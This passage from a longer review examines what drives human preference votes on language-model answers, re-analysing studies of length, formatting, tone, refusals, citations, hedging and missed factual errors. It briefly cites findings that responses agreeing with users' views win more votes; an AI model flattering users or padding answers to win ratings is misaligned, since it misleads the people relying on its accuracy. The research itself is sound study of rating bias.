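LMSYS found something close to this, although these imaginary voters would prefer the shorter of two equally complete answers. Voters impressed by length alone could produce the same coefficient.

If a model's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than those of an otherwise equal rival, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives it an advantage of about 0.26, which style control removes. This correction makes the ranking fairer if voters were impressed by padding, but it takes away deserved credit if they wanted complete answers.

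Loading time is a similar case. Scale compared versions of Claude models that reason at length before answering with versions that answer directly. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, presumably because the extra time improved their answers. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, but the direct version only from 2nd to 4th. The control may have removed part of the benefit of the reasoning.

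Style control can also remove too little. LMSYS's 2024 version had no measure of tone, so any advantage from a cheerful manner still counted towards a model's strength. A count of headers doesn't distinguish headers that help the reader from headers in a two-sentence answer. The corrected score therefore estimates how a model would do if responses did not differ in a few countable ways, and is only a rough measure of substance.

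LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Changing an answer's style while keeping its content would separate the two explanations, which votes on existing answers cannot do.

### Adding measures of content

Without running an experiment, researchers can still measure more properties, including some related to quality. Hu and colleagues did this in 2023 with comparisons OpenAI released in 2020, in which raters chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. For 5,000 pairs, they used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was fluent and clear and kept the post's purpose and style, and to count the facts it had invented. They computed each summary's length and its overlap with the post.

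They then treated each factor as a player in a tournament. If a fluent, long summary with no invented facts beats a fluent, short one with many, fluency cancels out because both have it. "Long" and "no invented facts" then each record a win over "short" and "many invented facts". A Bradley–Terry model estimates each factor's strength from all these wins.

Keeping the purpose of the post had the highest strength, at 0.074, followed by clarity, matching the style of the post, and fluency. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh, at 0.038, just ahead of being in the longest quarter of summaries, at 0.034. Having many invented facts ranked last, at 0.007, while being in the shortest quarter scored 0.014. In this kind of model, the probability that one factor beats another is its share of their combined strength, so "no invented facts" would beat "many" about 85% of the time, and "longest"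 would beat "shortest" about 71% of the time.

By this measure, a large difference in factual accuracy mattered more than a large difference in length. Raters could compare each summary with a short post, which is much easier than checking an answer about the world. The method also credits every factor of a winning summary, whether or not it contributed to the win. Hu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but meaningless factors they added as a test did not rank near the top or the bottom. In a small manual check, GPT-4's judgments about invented facts were right 89% of the time.

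Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that people favoured responses that supported their stance and disliked those that acknowledged the model's limits. People were also less sensitive to errors than advanced language models acting as judges. Agreement is confounded with accuracy, because a response that agrees with a user who is right is also correct. Separating the two requires a sound measure of accuracy, which is harder to get than a word count.

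*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM scores and an automatic classifier that estimates how likely a text is to show qualities such as reasoning, compassion or toxicity. A combined measure of reasoning and nuance was the best predictor of which response got the highest score. Its coefficient was 1.036, so a rise of 0.1 on this 0-to-1 measure raises the odds of getting the highest score by about 11% (e^0.1036 ≈ 1.11). The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of a full unit by ten, which overstates the effect of small changes in a logistic model.

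Length was not among the predictors, and a longer response has more room for reasons and several points of view. The 50-word limit in PRISM should have made this less of a problem than on Arena, but probably didn't remove it.

### Letting the data suggest the features

In all of these studies the researchers decided in advance what to measure, so they could not find an influence that nobody had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had software look for the features:

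1. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and subtracted one response's list from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with a few of 32 features, about four per pair.
3. A language model looked at pairs with high values of a feature and described in words what distinguished the responses. A second model tested the description on other pairs, and the researchers kept only the features that passed.
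4. For each feature, they ran a logistic regression of the label on that feature and the difference in word count.

The analysis covered seven datasets. On Arena, responses with Markdown formatting won 19 percentage points more often than responses of the same length without it, and responses that refused the request won 31 points less often.

LMSYS found only small effects of formatting, compared with 19 points in the study by Movva and colleagues. One reason is probably that LMSYS controlled for which models wrote the responses and the newer study did not. If stronger models use more formatting, the 19 points include some of their advantage. LMSYS also split formatting into three counts, each with its own coefficient, while the newer study combined headings, lists and bold text into one feature. Neither figure is wrong, but 19 points overestimates what a single model would gain by adding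 headings.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might determine the label there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore apply to questions with no single right answer, and cannot show whether voters would accept a wrong answer because of its layout.

The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Arena's voters penalized refusals, but in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often than refusals. In PRISM, where many conversations covered controversial subjects, a neutral and formal tone raised the win rate by 9 points, whereas on Arena neutral responses did worse than cheerful ones. Reddit users preferred informal language. They also tended to favor responses that pointed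 to outside resources, according to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which compares people with automated judges. A coefficient for tone or refusal therefore applies to the people, prompts and instructions behind one dataset and shouldn't be assumed to hold for raters in general.

### Drivers without stated criteria

The Arena and Scale regressions identify what drives votes, but they don't show a gap between what voters say they value and what they vote for, because neither organisation's analysis includes stated values. Many voters may want long answers, as a good number of PRISM participants said they did. The regressions also include no measure of accuracy. When LMSYS calls length the dominant factor, it means dominant among four style features, and the coefficient doesn't show how many factual errors a longer answer could contain and still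 win.

The coefficients are also averages over everyone who voted. A length coefficient of 0.25 could mean that every voter leans slightly towards longer answers, or that half of them lean twice as strongly and the other half not at all. The pooled regression would look the same in both cases, but in the second, a survey in which half the voters asked for detail would match the votes well.

These uncertainties matter less for predicting what a reward model will learn because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices.

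Some studies come closer to the reasons raters would give. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) showed 50 paid raters pairs of responses from Arena and had them pick reasons for preferring one. A list of 21 kinds of reason covered more than 90% of their answers. However, these raters had not cast the original Arena votes.

Part of one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, Community Alignment, includes raters' written explanations of their choices. Using a language model to compare explanations with features, they found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four or so features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. So raters' reasons are related to how the responses differed. But a match only shows that a rater mentioned a real difference, not that this difference decided the choice.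 The 40% without a match could be due to vague explanations or missing features as easily as to poor self-knowledge.

Kyrychenko and colleagues' regression is the only one here that includes a stated priority. PRISM participants who agreed that an AI model should reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity than those who did not. But the regression didn't include a measure of whether a response reflected the participant's values, so it doesn't show whether people who say they want this reward it.

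## How much factual errors lower a rating

Finding out how much accuracy matters to raters requires checking the responses for errors and comparing the results with the ratings. Researchers have done this for product descriptions, programming answers, medical advice and search results.

### Missed errors and discounted errors

As in the example of the wrong date, a rater may miss an error, or she may notice it and discount it because other qualities outweigh it. If raters notice a share q of all errors and take off d points for each one they notice, an error lowers the score on average by

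q × d.

If raters notice a quarter of the errors and take off 1.2 points for each one they notice, an error lowers the rating by 0.3 points on average. The average is the same if raters notice every error and take off 0.3 points each time. A regression of scores on a fact-checker's list of errors gives the same estimate for both groups, although pointing out every error would quadruple the average penalty in the first group and change nothing in the second.

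Separating q from d requires a fact-check of the response, the rater's own judgment of its accuracy, and her score. Most studies have only two of these.

### Refusals cost more than factual errors

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, some from four language models and some from the human-written reference answers in their datasets. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions or how-to instructions. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each text had any of ten kinds of error:

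- harmful or offensive content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a detail of the article in a summary
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, imagining that they had sent the prompt. The study produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

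The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors with Lasso regression, which penalises large weights. In its usual form, it chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (score − predicted score)² + α Σ |w|,

where n is the number of texts and α sets the strength of the penalty (here 0.01). The penalty shrinks every weight and sets the smallest to exactly zero. A weight of 0.5 means that the regression expects a text with that error to score half a point lower.

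Six of the ten error types received a weight. Refusal had by far the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered the score much less. The four with no weight were the rarest, and the penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors more. If an error occurs in a share p of the texts, independently of the others, the penalty reduces its weight by about α / (p(1 − p)). For an error in 1% of texts, that is about one point, so harmful content could have lowered a text's score by most of a point and still received no weight.

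Rarity does not explain why factual errors count for less than refusals, because refusals were rarer. Averaged over the five sources of text, the crowdworkers marked refusals in 1.9% of cases and factual errors in 6.0%. By the same formula, the penalty lowers the weight for refusals by about 0.54 points and the weight for factual errors by about 0.18, so the difference would be larger without the penalty.

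Even a rater who cares about accuracy could produce these weights, because the yes-or-no marks do not record how serious an error was. A refusal gives the user nothing, while a product description with one wrong detail is still mostly usable.

The marks are also less reliable for factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. In a second experiment, which also varied how assertive the responses were, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of the ordinary responses, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of the sample they checked themselves. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The people who gave the overall scores did not, and probably noticed even fewer errors.

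Suppose 20 of 100 texts contain a factual error, each error lowers the score by one point, and the crowdworkers mark four texts as containing one. If all four marks are right, the marked texts lose 1 point on average and the other 96, which contain the remaining 16 errors, lose 0.17. The difference is 0.83, close to the true effect of 1 point. If only two of the marks are right, the marked texts lose 0.5 and the others 0.19, so the difference is 0.31. False alarms therefore distort the estimate far more than missed errors.

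Hosking and colleagues never asked the scorers what they prioritised, so these weights show what influenced the scores but not whether that differed from what the scorers believed they prioritised. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may refuse less or make errors that are harder to spot.

### How a bad impression spreads

An attention check for crowdworkers suggests that false alarms did occur. The researchers sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly gave the mismatched response the lower overall score more than 97% of the time.

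Crowdworkers were instructed to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", so a correct pancake recipe should have counted as factually correct even if the request was about changing a tyre. They still marked mismatched responses as factually wrong and as self-contradictory more often, but did not give them worse marks for repetition, refusal or formatting.

Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters quickly form an overall opinion of a response and that opinion affects how they judge each type of error. Here it affected ratings of factual accuracy, which takes effort to check, but not of refusal, which is easy to see. Some crowdworkers may instead have misunderstood the question, since a summary of the wrong article does get the right article's facts wrong. In either case, raters marked some responses as having factual errors because of a different fault.

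A halo effect can also make accuracy look more important than it is. If one group marks a response as inaccurate because they dislike it for missing the point, and the other group gives it a low score for missing the point, part of the effect of relevance may appear in the regression as an effect of accuracy.

The crowdworkers who marked errors then gave an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's scores were. The researchers attributed this to priming, meaning that people gave errors more weight because they had just looked for them. That would fit the idea that raters penalise errors once they notice them. But in this group the same person supplied both the marks and the score, so a halo effect would also strengthen the relationship. Comparing both groups' scores with the researchers' own fact-checks would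 be a fairer test.

### Programmers who could run the code

Code is easier to check than a news summary because a rater can run it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) first examined 517 answers that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave to programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants rated both answers for correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness, and then chose one. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. Each participant completed about five questions in 20 minutes, which gave 56 comparisons in total.

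Participants preferred the human answers to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. They rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT) and almost equally comprehensive. In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve participants named correctness as the main factor in their choices. As a group, then, they chose in line with what they said they valued.

Their judgments of correctness were often wrong, however. Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of its answers would have been incorrect if participants had picked them at random. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only around 20 times, so the gap between 77% and 63% is only about three answers. The percentages are also approximate, because a 34.82% preference for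 ChatGPT would mean 19.5 of the 56 comparisons. An earlier version of the paper, which Hosking and colleagues cite, put that preference at 39%.

The interviews suggest that participants mostly missed the errors rather than noticing and discounting them. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. Four also said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, so some may have discounted errors they noticed. Measuring this would require counting how often people choose an answer that they themselves rated as less correct.

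### Clinicians' choices and their own accuracy ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, did that count for medical answers. Their data came from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. The 9,236 prompts ranged from short questions to detailed patient cases. Clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 counted as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or was unsafe.

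For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had both a clinician's choice and the same clinician's ratings of the two answers. The table is derived from the percentages they report.

| Criterion | Chosen answer had the higher rating | Equal ratings | Chosen answer had the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
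| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

When a clinician rated the two answers differently for accuracy, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time (61.0% of comparisons out of the 63.1% where the ratings differed). Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 39.0% of comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no more accurate than the other. Nearly all of these were ties, though, which left clinicians free to choose on other grounds. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

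The 97% probably overstates how much accuracy influences preferences, because a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate. It also doesn't measure how many errors clinicians missed. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose in a fluent answer, rates the answer as accurate and then prefers it, her choice counts as consistent with accuracy in the table. Finding such cases would require an independent check of the medical claims.

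The researchers also tested how well different groups of properties predict the choice. They fitted a logistic regression to each group and reported McFadden's pseudo-R²,

1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no predictors),

which is 0 if the properties do not help at all. Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, and signs of refusing or referring the patient elsewhere only 0.0002. The paper calls the second group "surface" features and concludes that they explain slightly more than safety does.

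Each group explains most of what the other explains. All the properties together reached 0.731, so adding length, clarity and completeness to the rest raises the figure by at most 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness raises it by about 0.14. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is less safe. The regression does not show how much length alone contributed.

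Elhassan and colleagues base their claim that preference is a poor guide to safety partly on comparisons between whole models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second to last in preference, failed in 6.8%. They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the figures in their table of 12 models give about −0.06, which is practically none. The models also answered different questions. Only those that accept images were given the heart traces, where 87% of accuracy ratings were failures, so a model's failure rate depends partly on which cases it received.

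Longer answers won more often, but 50% of their accuracy ratings were failures, compared with 24% for short answers. For short answers, a model's preference score rose with its accuracy (correlation 0.62) and harmlessness (0.25). For long answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. Only the last of these is negative, and it is weak, so the correlations do not support the paper's claim that preference and safety are negatively associated for both short and long answers.

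One explanation is that clinicians find errors more easily in a short answer. Long answers may also have come from harder cases, in which every model made mistakes. The figures need some caution. The harmlessness failure rates for short and long answers (23% and 50%) are both higher than any model's rate in the main table, so the two calculations probably used different data.

To correct for this, the researchers reversed every choice in which the clinician had rated the winner as less accurate or more harmful. When they ranked the models again, several changed places. At most about 6% of choices in the 5,168 comparisons with full ratings qualified for reversal, so these changes may mean that many models were already close together.

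### Citations that do not support the claim

Raters of search results can judge an answer by its citations without opening them, and some people explicitly ask for sources. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imagined model and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Some of them meant claims with sources, while others meant expert opinion or even unpopular views.

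In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. Crowdworkers first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each answer was "helpful and informative". They checked whether the citations supported the answer's sentences only after giving this rating.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support |
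|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Raters found the engines with the least accurate citations the most useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points. Liu and colleagues think this happened because an engine that copies sentences from web pages can cite them accurately even if they do not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution. If raters marked such answers down for being irrelevant, the correlation does not show that they prefer inaccurate citations.

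The relationship also reverses across question types. In a set of real Google queries, answers to questions with a short factual answer were rated 4.62 for usefulness, and 77.4% of their citations supported them. For questions with no ready answer on Wikipedia, the figures were 4.52 and 73.5%. Easy questions presumably get answers that are both more useful and better supported.

The crowdworkers rated usefulness before they checked the citations, so the study cannot show that they gave little weight to bad citations. A second usefulness rating after the check would have shown how much bad citations mattered to them. Liu and colleagues also point out that an unsupported sentence may be true, so the results are evidence about how easily readers could verify an answer, not about factual errors.

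In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in votes from users who had asked their own questions. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models with web search and added differences in citations to the Bradley–Terry model. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209) and longer answers (0.334).

For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of claims with a supporting citation and 0.27 for the number with an irrelevant one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

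If users had opened the links and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. The near-equal coefficients suggest that most users either did not check or did not mind, but votes alone don't show which. The result is only a correlation, and the language model that produced the labels can make mistakes. Long answers also have room for more claims of every kind, so part of both coefficients may reflect the amount of content. The lack of an effect from contradictory citations is harder to interpret, since there may have been too few cases to detect a real penalty.

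Length had less than half as large an effect on questions that asked for a specific fact as in the full data (0.156). Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's ordinary chat, with citations turned off. Over all 544 votes, the two versions did about equally well, but on factual questions users significantly preferred the one with search. Users couldn't see citations, so citations can't explain this preference. The most likely reason is that the facts were more precise and current, although nobody checked the answers for errors.

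## Experiments that change how a response is written

Regressions cannot show whether long, confident answers win because of their wording or their content. Researchers can test this with a controlled perturbation, in which they change one property of a response, keep everything else the same, and compare how people judge the two versions. If they randomly assign which version each rater sees, a consistent difference between the judgments must come from the change.

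### What else changes in a rewrite

It is hard to change one feature of a response and keep everything else the same. A researcher can remove bold text without changing any words, but a new tone usually requires new sentences. Hosking and colleagues give an example from Command 52B, a commercial model made by Cohere. When they asked it how to make sloe gin, it produced a recipe with sloes, sugar and spices. When they also told it to be cautious, it produced a disclaimer and a rough description of how to make ordinary gin. A rater might prefer the first response because it answers the question, not because it is less cautious in tone.

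Rewriting a response to change its tone can also change its length, content and number of errors. Changes in the number of errors especially complicate tests of whether tone makes raters miss them. Suppose raters mark an error in 4% of plain responses and 2% of assertive ones. If 20% of both actually contain an error, raters missed more in the assertive responses. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, raters found one error in five in both, so tone made no difference to how well they caught errors. Only a separate fact-check of both versions can distinguish these cases.

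Rewriting a response without changing its content is easier when the answer is a single fact. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prompted a model to write 50 sentences that gave the same short answer at five levels of confidence. But the lowest level required it to refuse to answer, which changes the content as well as the tone.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines unintended shifts in certainty. Participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a language model's rewrite and judged which sounded more confident. Experiments that use a model to shorten or reformat responses need a similar check, since the new version may also sound more certain.

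The method also works on reward models, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). People are harder to test this way because they may remember the first version of a response when they see the second.

### Hidden instructions for tone and complexity

For their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated responses from five language models with no special instruction and with each of four instructions that raters could not see:

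- **Cautious:** respond in an uncertain and defensive way, as if unfamiliar with the topic.
- **Assertive:** respond with authority, as if very knowledgeable.
- **Simple:** use short words, as if talking to a child.
- **Complex:** use long words and technical terms, as if an expert.

The experiment produced 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions worked, although simple responses also seemed less assertive.

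To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 responses for each type of error, producing what they call "expert" annotations. They probably checked more carefully than the crowdworkers, but they knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each response. The table gives the percentage of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Version | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers | Difference (points, before rounding) |
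|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive responses and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found more errors in assertive responses than in ordinary ones, and the fewest in cautious responses, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The pattern was similar for responses that misrepresented the request. Crowdworkers marked this problem in 2.6% of assertive responses and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers marked it in 19.3% and 14.6%. Complexity made little difference to the number of factual errors crowdworkers marked.

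The researchers' percentages are based on only about 48 to 60 checked responses per version, such as 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the 17-point difference between assertive and cautious responses has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is probably real. The 6-point difference between assertive and ordinary responses could easily be due to chance.

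Even a reliable contrast would not prove that people check cautious responses better. If 12 of 100 cautious responses contain an error and crowdworkers mark seven responses as wrong, they may have found seven of the 12, or they may have found two and wrongly marked five others because the tone made them suspicious. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the marks with the fact-checks for each response.

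Individual crowdworkers may also notice more errors than the table shows. In the first study, which had a similar setup, Hosking and colleagues combined four people's marks by majority vote and counted a tie as half. If each person independently notices 20% of errors, the combined figure is only about 10%.

The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main error analysis and report that including them did not significantly change their conclusions. But if the models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious responses would contain fewer errors because they answered easier ones.

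Cautious responses received the lowest overall scores, while assertive and complex ones scored slightly above the ordinary versions. Across all responses, overall quality correlated with rated assertiveness (0.68) and rated complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, good responses may seem more assertive. This is more likely because crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and some of the prompts asked for product descriptions, which are meant to persuade.

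### Hedges and explanations around a fixed answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept the answers fixed so that the error rate would not change. They took three language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and generated nine versions of the text around each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

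Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one version per question, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Their estimates fell with each step towards "not sure" and rose as explanations got longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

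The content of the explanations also varied. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. The long low-confidence version suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Participants who doubted this answer may have been reacting to the bad argument as much as to the words "not completely sure". The nine-word versions avoid this problem.

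Other experiments have found similar effects on trust. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, participants were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, but their answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often and to rate the responses more highly.

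A model's explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In a 24-person experiment described by Aalborg University, participants found confident answers more credible overall, but some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied heavily on language models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

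Friendliness can have a similar effect to confidence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more with a warm chatbot, but the effect was statistically significant only when its answer was wrong.

A rater who wants a correct answer but can't check it can reasonably distrust a hedged one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers from language models were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But hedging is a weak sign of error, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A rater who relies on it is still trying to reward accuracy.

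Hedges could be better evidence of whether an answer is right if their wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments where the two agreed. In this subset, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who had seen the models' default explanations. Readers would still have to interpret the hedges correctly. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%.

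Most of these experiments measured trust, agreement or belief, not which of two responses people prefer. Raters who care about accuracy plausibly prefer responses they believe, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds some indirect support. Participants judged a chatbot's responses before and after learning whether each was correct. Their trust fell by 1.42 points on average when they learned a response was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned it was correct, while confidence indicators had only a very small effect. However, telling participants about an error also draws their attention to it, which doesn't happen when someone labels an ordinary pair of responses.

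### Planted errors, poor grammar and short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested what raters prefer when one answer has factual errors and another has language errors or is half as long. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three had factual errors of varying number and severity, and two imitated English learners who make spelling or grammar mistakes. They reviewed the answers and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

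They then had 377 crowdworkers compare every pair in both orders, a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The expected score of version A against version B, with a tie counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

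A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

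Among crowdworkers, several major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. A full-length answer with major errors would therefore have an expected score of 58% against a correct one half as long. Among experts, major errors lowered the rating by 270 points and halving the length lowered it by 133, so the same full-length answer would have an expected score of 31%.

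According to the paper's abstract, answers with factual errors were rated higher than short or ungrammatical ones. The table only partly supports this. Experts rated ungrammatical answers well above answers with several minor or major factual errors. Crowdworkers rated answers with major factual errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, a difference that is probably noise. Among the 50-word answers, most of which are not in the table, crowdworkers rated the one with a minor factual error 32 points above the correct one, though they probably didn't want the error.

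Some of the major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. When Wu and Aji collected separate ratings for accuracy, crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963. The accuracy ratings should have differed more if crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about other qualities. They probably did not read or check the answers closely, although they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

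GPT-4 wrote each version separately instead of editing a common text, so the versions also differed in more than their errors. A 50-word answer generally contains less advice than a 100-word one, so the length result reflects both length and content. The expert ratings are uncertain too, because experts compared each version only about 33 times on average.

### Reversing which document is longer

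In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting contract clauses and analysing court filings, with instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate. Practising lawyers preferred the version meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. That version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so it is unclear from this result whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to length.

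The researchers then kept the excellent documents and had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones. The target length was

new length = 2 × (length of the excellent document) − (old length of the weaker document).

If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The excellent document would then be 500 words shorter instead of 500 words longer.

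Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before. The excellent document won 70.3% of the original comparisons but 43.7% of the altered ones, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to separate length from everything else. If L is the advantage from being longer and Q is the remaining advantage of the excellent document, both in percentage points, then

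50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance, and the excellent document would win about 57% of the time if both documents were the same length. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2.

The calculation assumes that only the sign of the length effect changes, but a model asked to write twice as many words may add useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They could have partly checked this by also regenerating the weaker documents at their original length, to see how much regeneration alone changes lawyers' choices. The label "excellent" also comes from the instruction the model received, not from an independent assessment of the document. The 43.7% is therefore not proof that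 lawyers chose worse work because it was longer.

### Ranking the causal evidence

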